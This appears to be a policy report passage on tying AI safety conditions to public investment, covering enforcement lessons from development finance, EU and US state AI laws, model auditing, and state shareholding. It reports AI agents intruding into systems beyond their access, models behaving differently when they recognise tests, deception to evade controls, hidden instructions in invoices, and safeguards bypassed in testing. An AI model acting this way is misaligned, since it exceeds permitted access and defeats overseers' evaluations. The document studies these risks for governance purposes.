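A deposit would solve this problem. IFC/MIGA recommended that clients set aside money that the IFC could use to repair harm if the clients failed to meet the standards. An AI startup could put part of its new money in an account held by a third party, who would release it only when the laboratory confirmed the test. With D at 95% and A at 90%, a deposit of about £351,000 would be enough to make testing worthwhile. If the startup expected to lose the deposit only after a three-year dispute, and discounted future money at 20% a year, the deposit would have to be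 about £606,000. The rule against contractual penalties might apply here too, so the contract should explain why the amount is reasonable.

The US Treasury's right to appoint directors at bailed-out banks had similar strengths, because a bank could not hide a missed dividend and the trigger was fixed in advance.

Frontier developers are harder to deter. In the earlier example, losing the $5bn investor cost OpenAI about $50m. If skipping a test brought in $200m by allowing a faster release, the threat of withdrawal would be too small to deter it, even if the fund were certain to detect the breach. The fund would need a penalty that doesn't depend on its own money, such as a court order or the loss of a government contract.

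The inequality doesn't account for companies that break promises because they don't know how to keep them. Clients valued the IFC's help once they got it, but they told the reviewers that they got too little while planning projects and that the IFC often sent its experts only after problems had arisen. A young AI company with no safety staff may likewise need an experienced tester more than a penalty.

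### What defenders of the system reply

Defenders of development finance can argue that the CAO's cases give a misleading picture. The IFC invests in places where many companies start with weak practices, so a factory that still breaks a standard may be much safer than it was. This is consistent with the CAO's finding that the IFC's supervision of Bridge improved in some respects. The reviewers also thought the flexibility of the standards was a strength in many cases, because it let staff fit the requirements to the company.

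Defenders of the conditions can also point to harm that never happened. The IFC turns some projects away, and others are redesigned before outsiders see them. Staff may also supervise more carefully because they know that people can complain. IFC/MIGA regard this last effect as important but say that nobody has tried to measure it. A rejected company may find another lender that sets no conditions, in which case the refusal protects only the IFC's reputation.

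Mediation has produced some of the clearest successes. Between 2013 and 2019 the CAO reached full or partial agreement in about three-quarters of the cases it mediated. One complaint, made by more than 400 people in 2018, concerned a container terminal in Lomé, the capital of Togo, whose construction had left people without their homes or work. By the time of the agreement in October 2023, 160 were still taking part. They got food, a year's health insurance and help to start small businesses, and the CAO reports that 90 people have had their livelihoods restored.

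Mediation works only if the company agrees to it. Of the 30 complaints that went to the CAO's compliance staff rather than to mediation between 2016 and 2019, the company alone had refused mediation in half, and both sides had refused in another fifth. An AI company would have little reason to negotiate with cyberattack victims it could not identify, so mediation would be more useful for complaints by its own staff or customers.

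The argument about a low starting point applies better to AI startups than to frontier developers. A startup that has never tested a model can improve a lot in a year, and an investor that demanded perfection at the outset would find no startups to fund. Frontier developers already publish safety policies and employ specialists, so a condition would mostly have to stop them from weakening their existing practices, and enforcement matters most for that kind of condition.

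Critics say the problems are more common than a few famous cases suggest. Accountability Counsel's *IFC Sustainability Framework Review* (2025) cites a 2025 Bloomberg investigation, which reported allegations that private hospitals funded by the IFC had detained patients until they paid their bills. Bank Information Center says its monitoring has identified "significant gaps between policy and implementation", particularly in the World Bank Group's private investments. It wants the IFC's revised framework to state clearly what influence the IFC has over its clients and when the IFC must use it. Accountability Counsel and Bank Information Center are campaigning organisations that look for failures, so they can show that breaches continue but not how common they are.

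### The European Investment Bank's looser wording

While campaigners ask the IFC for firmer rules, the European Investment Bank (EIB), owned by the EU's member states, has loosened its own. Chase-Lubitz (2026) reported in *Devex Invested* that in October 2025 the bank replaced its detailed procedures for environmental and social due diligence with more general language. Anna Roggenbuck of Bankwatch, a network that monitors public banks, told her that the change had prompted concerns about weaker internal checks on projects. The bank is under pressure to show that it can act faster, and it is lending more for defence and European industry.

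The EIB has kept its environmental goals. It still calls itself the EU's climate bank and says that a record €57bn of its 2025 financing went to green projects. General wording can also be better than a long checklist if experienced staff apply it, because they can concentrate on the largest risks. It is too early to know whether the EIB's projects will cause more harm.

The change does make it harder to hold the bank to its own rules. Staff who skip a site visit required before approval have clearly broken a rule, but staff told only to assess risks appropriately can argue that a telephone call was enough. With the vaguer instruction, a complaints body has less to measure staff against, and managers have an easier excuse for not acting. Similarly, if an AI fund promised only to "consider safety" in its investments and then funded a company that had never tested its models, outsiders would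 struggle to show that the fund had broken its promise.

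## What could an AI safety condition require, and who would check it?

A workable safety condition requires something that a person outside the company could see, count or test. The usual candidates vary considerably in how well they meet this standard.

| Requirement | Could an outsider tell whether the company met it? |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Easily for publication, hardly at all for whether staff follow it |
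| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, if an outside laboratory runs them, though their quality is harder to judge |
| Protection against theft of the model | Partly, by testing the defences |
| Incident reports | Only if someone else learns of the incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes for the rules, partly for how managers treat people who speak up |
| Fixed share of staff or computing for safety | Only with internal records and an agreed definition of safety work |
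| Outside audit | Yes |
| Right to delay a release | Yes for public releases, no for use inside the company |

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. Outsiders can compare this year's version with last year's, but they need internal records to see whether staff follow it. Requiring a framework is therefore a weak condition by itself, although it gives an auditor a standard to check the developer against.

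The fund should get test results directly from the laboratory, not from the company. The laboratory also needs to record which version it tested, because a company may keep training a model until shortly before release. The laboratory can do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file changes. The company would then certify that the model it releases has the same fingerprint.

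RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. Outside specialists can test a company's defences by trying to break into its systems. A good result shows that the defences were sound at the time of the test, but it does not rule out theft, because a thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

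A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or may have missed or hidden them. The fund can compare the company's reports with what customers, staff and the owners of affected systems say. Hugging Face, for example, had its own reasons to detect the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

Requiring a company to devote a fixed share of its spending to safety is probably the worst candidate, although it looks precise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received that amount. Outsiders had no way to check while the promise was in force. A company can also relabel ordinary work, such as blocking spam, as safety work, and even genuine safety spending may achieve little.

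### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois include several of these requirements for the largest developers, but only the EU and Californian rules are in force as of December 2026.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

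All these developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Signatories to the more detailed Code of Practice write a safety framework, generally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

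California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500m. These large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

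New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has no whistleblower protection (Davis Polk, 2026). The state is still building the offices that will apply the act. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

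Illinois went further in July 2026 with an act that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a redacted report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

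| Requirement | EU (in force) | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (mostly from January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Under the Code, sent to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests before release | Yes, for the most advanced models | Only those in the company's own framework | As in California | As in California |
| Model security | Yes, for the most advanced models | Company describes its practices and must follow them | As in California | As in California |
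| Incident reports | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channel to the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of staff or computing | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No | No | Yearly |
| Power to delay a release | The Commission can restrict a model | No | No | No |

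The American state laws mostly hold developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can comply more easily with a vague framework than with a strict one, and an Illinois auditor could still give it a clean report. California also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

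The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10bn in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300m in the EU, but at most $1m per violation in California and $3m for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

Congress may replace the state laws. A House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A later Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If a public investor wants a particular duty to last, writing it into the contract would be safer than referring to a state law that may not stay in force.

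### What a contract would add for a frontier developer

A contract could require notice of incidents that the law leaves out. In SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the act defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its 2026 intrusions met none of these definitions. A contract could cover any case in which a model gains access it should not have, whether or not anyone is harmed.

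A safety condition would also give the investor more information. Developers' incident reports to the states are confidential, as Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, so a shareholder has no right to read them. SB 53 is meant to protect the public and does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so investors have to protect their own money.

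The contract could also require the laboratory's result several weeks before release. California requires the risk summary only "before, or concurrently with" the release, which can leave an investor no time to act on it. The contract could make the EU's voluntary Code binding as well, which would matter most for a developer that has not signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

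Another gap is protection for staff who report safety concerns. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only if they go to the authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. An engineer on another team who writes to an investor is not covered, although other employment laws may help. The company could agree to let all staff raise safety concerns with a named person outside the company.

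### What a contract would add for a startup

Most companies that public funds back are far below these thresholds. A startup that received the Sovereign AI fund's maximum of 1 million processor hours could run about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is 1.4% of the American threshold and 14% of the European one. This assumes that each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a rough figure for widely used AI chips. Many startups don't train large models and instead build their products on someone else's.

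California's legislators left smaller companies out of the act to avoid burdening them, but wrote into it that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law. A typical startup therefore has to do little on AI safety to meet the Sovereign AI fund's expectation that its companies obey all applicable laws.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots sold in Europe to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The EU has postponed the Act's stricter rules for software with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, an investor's condition could be the main outside check on how a startup selling such software tests it.

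SB 53 requires developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations to report critical incidents and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil fines for breaking those rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500m. A startup that has raised a great deal of money but sells little could therefore have these duties without facing the fines. A public investor in such a company could attach its own consequence to the same duties, such as withholding a payment, without adding new ones.

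### Who can check an AI company now?

Governments, non-profit laboratories and commercial auditors can all examine models, but most of them see only what the developer chooses to show.

| Checker | Access | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Agreed with the developer | Cannot demand access |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its US counterpart | Voluntary agreements | Agreed with the developer | Cannot demand access |
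| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and test models | Before or after release | Few evaluators |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Whatever the developer grants, usually in confidence | Often a few weeks | Depends on the developer's goodwill |
| Auditors under the Illinois act, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | Yearly | Check compliance with the act, not whether a model is safe |

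The British institute has probably gone furthest. In December 2025 it reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and found ways around the safeguards of every one. That year Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American bodies access to unreleased safeguards and to some versions of their models without the usual protections. Testers need such versions to learn what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. But the British institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so a public fund could not ask a company for a safety certificate from the institute.

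A British fund could ask the company to grant the institute access, which would turn a voluntary arrangement into an obligation. The institute would have to agree, and it would probably not want to spend time on a ten-person startup. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers but little capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July disclosure from a company blog post.

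Independent evaluators often work quickly and on the developer's terms. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had a few weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR called this a relatively short time and said it had tried the model only in simple set-ups. Later that year, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. A safety condition should therefore guarantee a minimum testing period and let the evaluator tell the fund, without the company's approval, whether it finished testing.

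Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict of interest and notes that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. These cover access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw. A public fund could solve part of the problem by choosing and paying the evaluator instead of leaving that to the company.

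The Illinois act forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The act was not written with public funds in mind, but a fund that owns shares in both an AI developer and a testing company should not let the testing company audit the developer. The Sovereign AI fund could end up in this position because it invests in assurance.

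Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted standards, but AI auditing has few. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The objection is largely right for frontier models, although CCIA's members would rather avoid audits. Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers how a company organises its work, not what its models can do. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

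Outside the richest countries, a fund may find nobody nearby who is suitable to check its safety conditions. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker at evaluating and verifying AI than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

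### Why a model is harder to inspect than a power station

At the Tata Mundra power plant, an inspector could measure the temperature of the outflow and compare the reading with the 3°C limit. An inspector could also check resettlement by asking families where they live now. Site visits miss a lot, as the abuse at Bridge's schools showed, but violations like these leave evidence on site that an inspector could find.

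A dangerous ability in an AI model may not show up until someone finds the right way to ask for it. A laboratory that fails to get a model to carry out a cyberattack has shown only that its methods did not work in the time it had. Users may succeed later by building better software around the model or training it further. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A contract that requires a test but not serious elicitation will produce reassuring results with little effort.

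Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common. In early 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave up on a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have meant little.

An AI agent that passes every safety test could still act dangerously many times a day in use. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no dangerous act. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. If customers run the agent a million times a day, that allows up to about 3,000 dangerous acts daily. To bring the limit down to one a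 day, the laboratory would need about 3 million runs without a dangerous act. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use.

Safety conditions can also become outdated as models change. Developers release new versions every few months and adjust existing ones more often, whereas a power station's cooling system stays much the same for decades. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets each large developer set out in its framework what counts as a substantial modification. A fund should agree on its own definition with the developer, which could include any further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing power, or any new ability to act without human approval.

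The choice of test also matters, because a company can train its model to score well on a published one. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, 13 tests and 40 monthly rounds. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis rather than a forecast, and the simulation looked at satisfaction, which is different from safety. It still suggests that a fund should let its laboratory change the tests and keep them secret, though secrecy alone may not be enough.

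Insurers know roughly how often dams fail, but the most serious AI dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, have no track record. Qiao and colleagues think the conditions that could trigger catastrophic harm are not understood well enough. They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to shut a system down. This uncertainty is a reason for safety conditions to require actions from the company, since a condition that forbids catastrophe would be breached only when it was too late.

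### AI Now's conditions on federal money

The most detailed proposal for attaching conditions to public support for AI is *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. It would attach conditions to grants, loans, tax breaks and other federal support for data centres. The institute wants most of this support to end and says the conditions should not become an excuse for more of it.

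| Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Energy and pollution | The data centre pays the full cost of its power supply, uses renewable energy at all hours and has no diesel generators |
| Labour | Local staff employed directly, living wages, health insurance and no obstruction of unions |
| Corporate money and power | No state or local tax breaks, no share buybacks, pay of at most $5m for executives, and disclosure of parent companies and owners |
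| Local control | Full compliance with state and local approvals |
| Transparency | Monthly reports on water, energy, emissions and jobs |
| Safety of AI models | None |

The proposal has a heading on health and safety, but it covers working conditions. Its closest provision to competition policy applies subsidy limits to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a large firm cannot collect more by creating new ones. A government that adopted the whole list would have cleaner and fairer data centres but would learn nothing more about the AI models running in them. The conditions would often apply to the data centre's owner and not to the AI developer renting it.

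The enforcement rules are more useful for AI safety. If a company breached a condition, the agency would automatically claw back support in proportion to the breach. The company's own statement would not count as evidence of compliance. After repeated breaches, the company would lose its support, have to repay it with interest and be barred from future help. The agency would have to enforce these rules, which addresses the reluctance to act that weakened the IFC's conditions.

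AI Now can insist on independent evidence because that evidence already exists. An official can check a promise about jobs against the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, and can check who paid for a power line by reading audited utility bills. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI tests. A public fund that wanted an automatic penalty for a skipped test would first have to create such a record, for instance a register where approved laboratories enter each test they complete, with the date and the model's fingerprint. Several public funds could share the register.

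AI Now also criticises the CHIPS Act, under which the government preferred companies that committed to avoid share buybacks but did not require the commitment. Many of the act's conditions were not binding, and officials rolled them back. One of the stronger rules lets the Commerce Department recover up to the full amount of its support from a company that does prohibited research or licensing with "foreign entities of concern". AI Now recommends that governments use "must" for any condition they intend to be binding.

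### Conditions for a ten-person startup

The startup in this example uses other companies' models to build an AI agent that handles invoices for small firms. The agent could pay the wrong person, leak customers' data or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in an invoice. The startup does not need to test whether the models could help someone make biological weapons, because that is mainly the job of the companies that trained them.

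| Condition | Evidence due |
|---|---|
| Name one person responsible for safety. List the models you use and the data, accounts and tools each can reach. | The list, at signing and every six months |
| Do not let the agent move money above an agreed limit, or delete records, unless a person approves it. | A live demonstration to the fund's tester once a year |
| Before you launch a product or switch to a new model, run the agreed tests, including hidden instructions, and fix serious failures. | Dated results with the model's version, before launch; the tester repeats a random sample each year |
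| Follow the model supplier's rules. Tell us if the supplier warns or suspends you. | The supplier's notice, within three working days |
| Tell us if the agent does something it had no permission to do, or exposes customers' data, even if nobody is harmed. | A short notice within 72 hours, and causes and repairs within 30 days |
| Let any employee raise a safety concern with us. | The standard employment contract, at signing and after any change |
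| Talk to us before you train a large model yourself, or build a product for biology or cyberattacks. | Notice 30 days before you start, so that we can agree on further tests |

The supplier is a useful checker here because it can see how its model is used and has its own reasons to stop abuse. The last condition addresses a weakness in the IFC lawyers' draft code, which gave young companies the lightest duties regardless of what their technology could do. If meeting all the conditions took the startup 15 working days a year, that would be about 0.7% of ten people's time. The fund should pay the tester.

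### Conditions for a frontier developer

Frontier developers must already meet some of these requirements by law. The main additions are the early test, the wider definition of an incident and the pause before release. In the table, "wide internal use" means use by more than 100 employees, or by any agent that can change the company's main systems.

| Condition | Evidence due |
|---|---|
| Keep a public safety framework. Do not weaken it without telling us and publishing your reasons first. | The old and new texts, 30 days before the change |
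| Before release or wide internal use, give an approved laboratory at least 20 working days to test the model for cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and evading human control. Include a version without safeguards. | A notice from the laboratory to us: finished or not, passed or failed, and the model's fingerprint |
| Do not release the model, or begin wide internal use, until the laboratory has finished. If the model fails, the board must decide what to do and record why. | A certificate signed by a director, before release |
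| Have outside specialists try to steal the model's weights once a year. | The specialists' one-page opinion on whether the defences met the agreed level |
| Report any case in which a model gets access it should not have, in testing as well as in use. The clock starts at the first sign, not when you understand the cause. | Notice within 72 hours, with a fuller account within 30 days |
| Let all staff take safety concerns to an independent person, and do not punish them for it. | Employment contracts, and that person's yearly count of concerns and outcomes |
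| Have an independent auditor check all of this every year, with access to unredacted records. | The full report to the board; to us, a summary and a list of anything the auditor asked for and did not get |

The list leaves out any required share of staff or computing, for the reasons given above. It also keeps technical details from the fund, so a Singaporean or Gulf investor could ask for most of the items without triggering an American security review, though the pause before release might still trigger one.

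The auditor's list of refusals may be the most informative item, because a fund without technical staff cannot judge a cybersecurity test but can notice that the company withheld the same records two years running. The 20 working days are a compromise, longer than some evaluators have had but probably still too short to find everything a new model can do. A developer racing its competitors will resist them, so the laboratory should be able to begin testing an unfinished version and use the last days to check what changed.

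## Does owning a stake make the state a weaker regulator?

A government that invests in an AI company at home usually regulates that company too. Singapore does not regulate Anthropic, so the shares held by GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, create little conflict of interest. A British fund that backs British startups, or an American stake in OpenAI, would create more. Shares could give the state information and a voice that a regulator lacks, but they would also give it a financial interest in the company's growth, and so a reason to regulate it less strictly.

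### Information, influence and money

A shareholder with a right to prompt notice might have heard of OpenAI's 2026 incidents before EU officials did. An owner may also appoint directors, and banks performed better after the US Treasury appointed directors to their boards under TARP. These advantages matter more in the United States than in the EU because US federal testers cannot demand access to models.

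American officials have slowed AI releases without owning any part of the developer. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026 with an export order on Anthropic's models. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI began with about twenty vetted partners, according to Scenarica's newsletter article *The Shareholder's Brake*.

Scenarica's main argument is about how state ownership affects such decisions. Suppose the state holds 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6bn at the March 2026 valuation of $852bn. A safety agency then delays a model by six months, and OpenAI's value falls by 10%. The public has lost $4.26bn on paper. The official who manages the stake would be right to mention this loss when the government discusses the delay, because that official's job is to protect the investment. With a 50% stake, the same fall would mean a loss of $42.6bn.

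Governments already have a financial interest in company profits through taxes. The United States taxes them at 21%, so it receives $21 of every extra $100 in profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, and a 50% stake would add almost $40. A small stake therefore changes the state's incentives less than it may seem. But a fall in the share price is visible the same day, whereas nobody reports the tax lost when a model is delayed.

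Owning a stake also makes the state's fines less effective. If the state owns half of a company and fines it $1bn, private shareholders bear only $500m of the cost. The state would have to fine the company $2bn for them to bear the full $1bn.

### Evidence from utilities, hospitals and a carmaker

The closest statistical evidence comes from American environmental law, which applies to both public and private facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how often the two groups broke the rules and how regulators responded. They used records on about 4,100 power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011 and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, adjusting for factors such as facility size, county wealth and state.

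| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | About 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air breach | About 1% less likely | No |
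| Fine for a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | About 3% less likely | No |

The gap was largest for monitoring violations, in which a utility fails to take enough water samples or report the results on time. These failures depend mostly on management, and skipping an AI test would be a similar breach.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, but a public manager needs politicians to approve higher charges. A fine on a public utility also falls on the people the regulator is meant to protect. A public body can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings and court cases over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

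The results on punishment are weaker than those on compliance, since only the difference in fines was statistically significant among the punishment results. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air sample to all kinds of large polluters, the difference in compliance was no longer significant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules, so the regulator seldom had money at stake. The study is therefore better evidence about political sympathy than about a shareholder's interest in profit. A developer with a 5% public stake would still have private investors and competitors.

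Research on wastewater suggests that state ownership need not weaken regulation. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, report that government-owned facilities mostly responded more strongly to enforcement than private ones did. Government-owned plants other than municipal treatment works also committed fewer violations. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that public managers may have non-financial motives for improving performance.

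After General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, the US Treasury held most of the company's shares while the federal road safety agency regulated its cars. In 2010 the agency decided not to open an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in some GM cars. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The agency had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares, so state ownership may not explain the 2010 decision.

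### Norway's suspended exclusions

Norway has had to choose between an ethical rule and the value of its oil fund's shares, although it does not regulate the American technology companies in the fund. Between 2015 and 2025, Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, excluded 88 companies on the advice of the independent Council on Ethics, according to the council's report *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The council and the bank both published their reasons.

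In August 2025 Norway's oil fund, on the advice of its ethics council, sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers are used in the war in Gaza. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the sale would set a "template" for other companies. In Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he says that politicians paused the ethics rules because they could have forced the fund to sell technology shares worth up to $230bn, about 11% of its assets.

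In November 2025 Norway's parliament voted to suspend the Council on Ethics' recommendations on excluding companies. The pensions magazine IPE reported that parliament also told Norges Bank to postpone decisions under the old guidelines until the country had new ones. The council now gives the bank information about companies without advising it to exclude them.

The government reasonably argued that Parliament wants a broadly diversified fund, and that a fund that could not own the largest technology companies would miss much of the market. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that a large enough company is now "effectively shielded from divestment, regardless of its conduct". The Center thinks the government was worried that ethical problems with social media and AI would lead the council to recommend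 excluding more technology companies.

A committee led by a former central bank governor, Svein Gjedrem, proposed new rules on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics, summarises them:

- The council would remain independent and assess whether a company poses a risk of serious ethical breaches, but would no longer recommend what to do about it.
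- Norges Bank would choose the response. It would normally try to influence the company first, and could exclude it if that failed.
- The bank would continue to publish exclusions and the reasons for them.

Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would also let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. A Nordic centre for sustainable finance told him that this would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

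Norway has not decided yet. The government will consult on the report and then make a proposal, and most of the public argument so far has been about another recommendation, to allow shares in some makers of nuclear weapons (News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026)). The Labour government needs the votes of the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both parties dislike the report.

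Norwegian politicians suspended the fund's ethical rules before it had to sell any of the large technology companies. The state did not control those companies and owned only a small part of each. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, describes a Norwegian welfare state that depends wholly on the fund's returns, and asks whether the country can still afford its ethical standards. American politicians could become just as reluctant to risk the returns of a fund that paid for schools or sent money to households.

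### From grants to shares at Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration went from funding Intel to owning part of it, converting unpaid awards, mostly from the CHIPS Act, into a 9.9% stake without needing new money from Congress. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby describes the result as a Biden-era grant policy funding a Trump-era policy of buying shares.

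When the government became Intel's largest shareholder, it gave up the power to withhold the company's awards. It gained little influence in exchange because it accepted a passive stake.

The government now loses money when its decisions hurt Intel, because it owns a stake that Mallaby valued at tens of billions of dollars in July 2026. The Commerce Department, which made the deal, also issues the export rules that determine where Intel can sell its chips. A year is too short to tell whether the department treats Intel more gently as a result.

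The Commerce Department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. If the department also held the government's shares in an AI developer, it would be testing the models of a company it partly owned.

### The American proposals for AI companies

By July 2026 the US government had announced 30 investments in companies, worth $26.7bn in total, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump has suggested adding the largest AI developers. In June he told reporters that these companies could give "pieces" to the American public, which would become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

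OpenAI had proposed something similar in April, a Public Wealth Fund that could pay its returns to households. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The plan that Deutscher describes involves donated shares and a share of the profits, with no mention of votes, board seats or safety duties, and its terms were still unsettled.

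U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would go much further. It would impose a tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200m a year in receipts from AI or advanced robotics. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so the government would own half. Every existing owner's stake would halve, and GIC's 1% of Anthropic would become 0.5%. Whenever the company issued more shares later, it would have to issue more to the Treasury too.

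| | Intel | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 9.9% | 5% | 50% of every company covered |
| How the state gets it | In exchange for unpaid awards | As a gift | As a tax |
| Votes | Generally cast with the board | None mentioned | Half of each class of share |
| Board seats | None | None mentioned | As many as the shares can elect |
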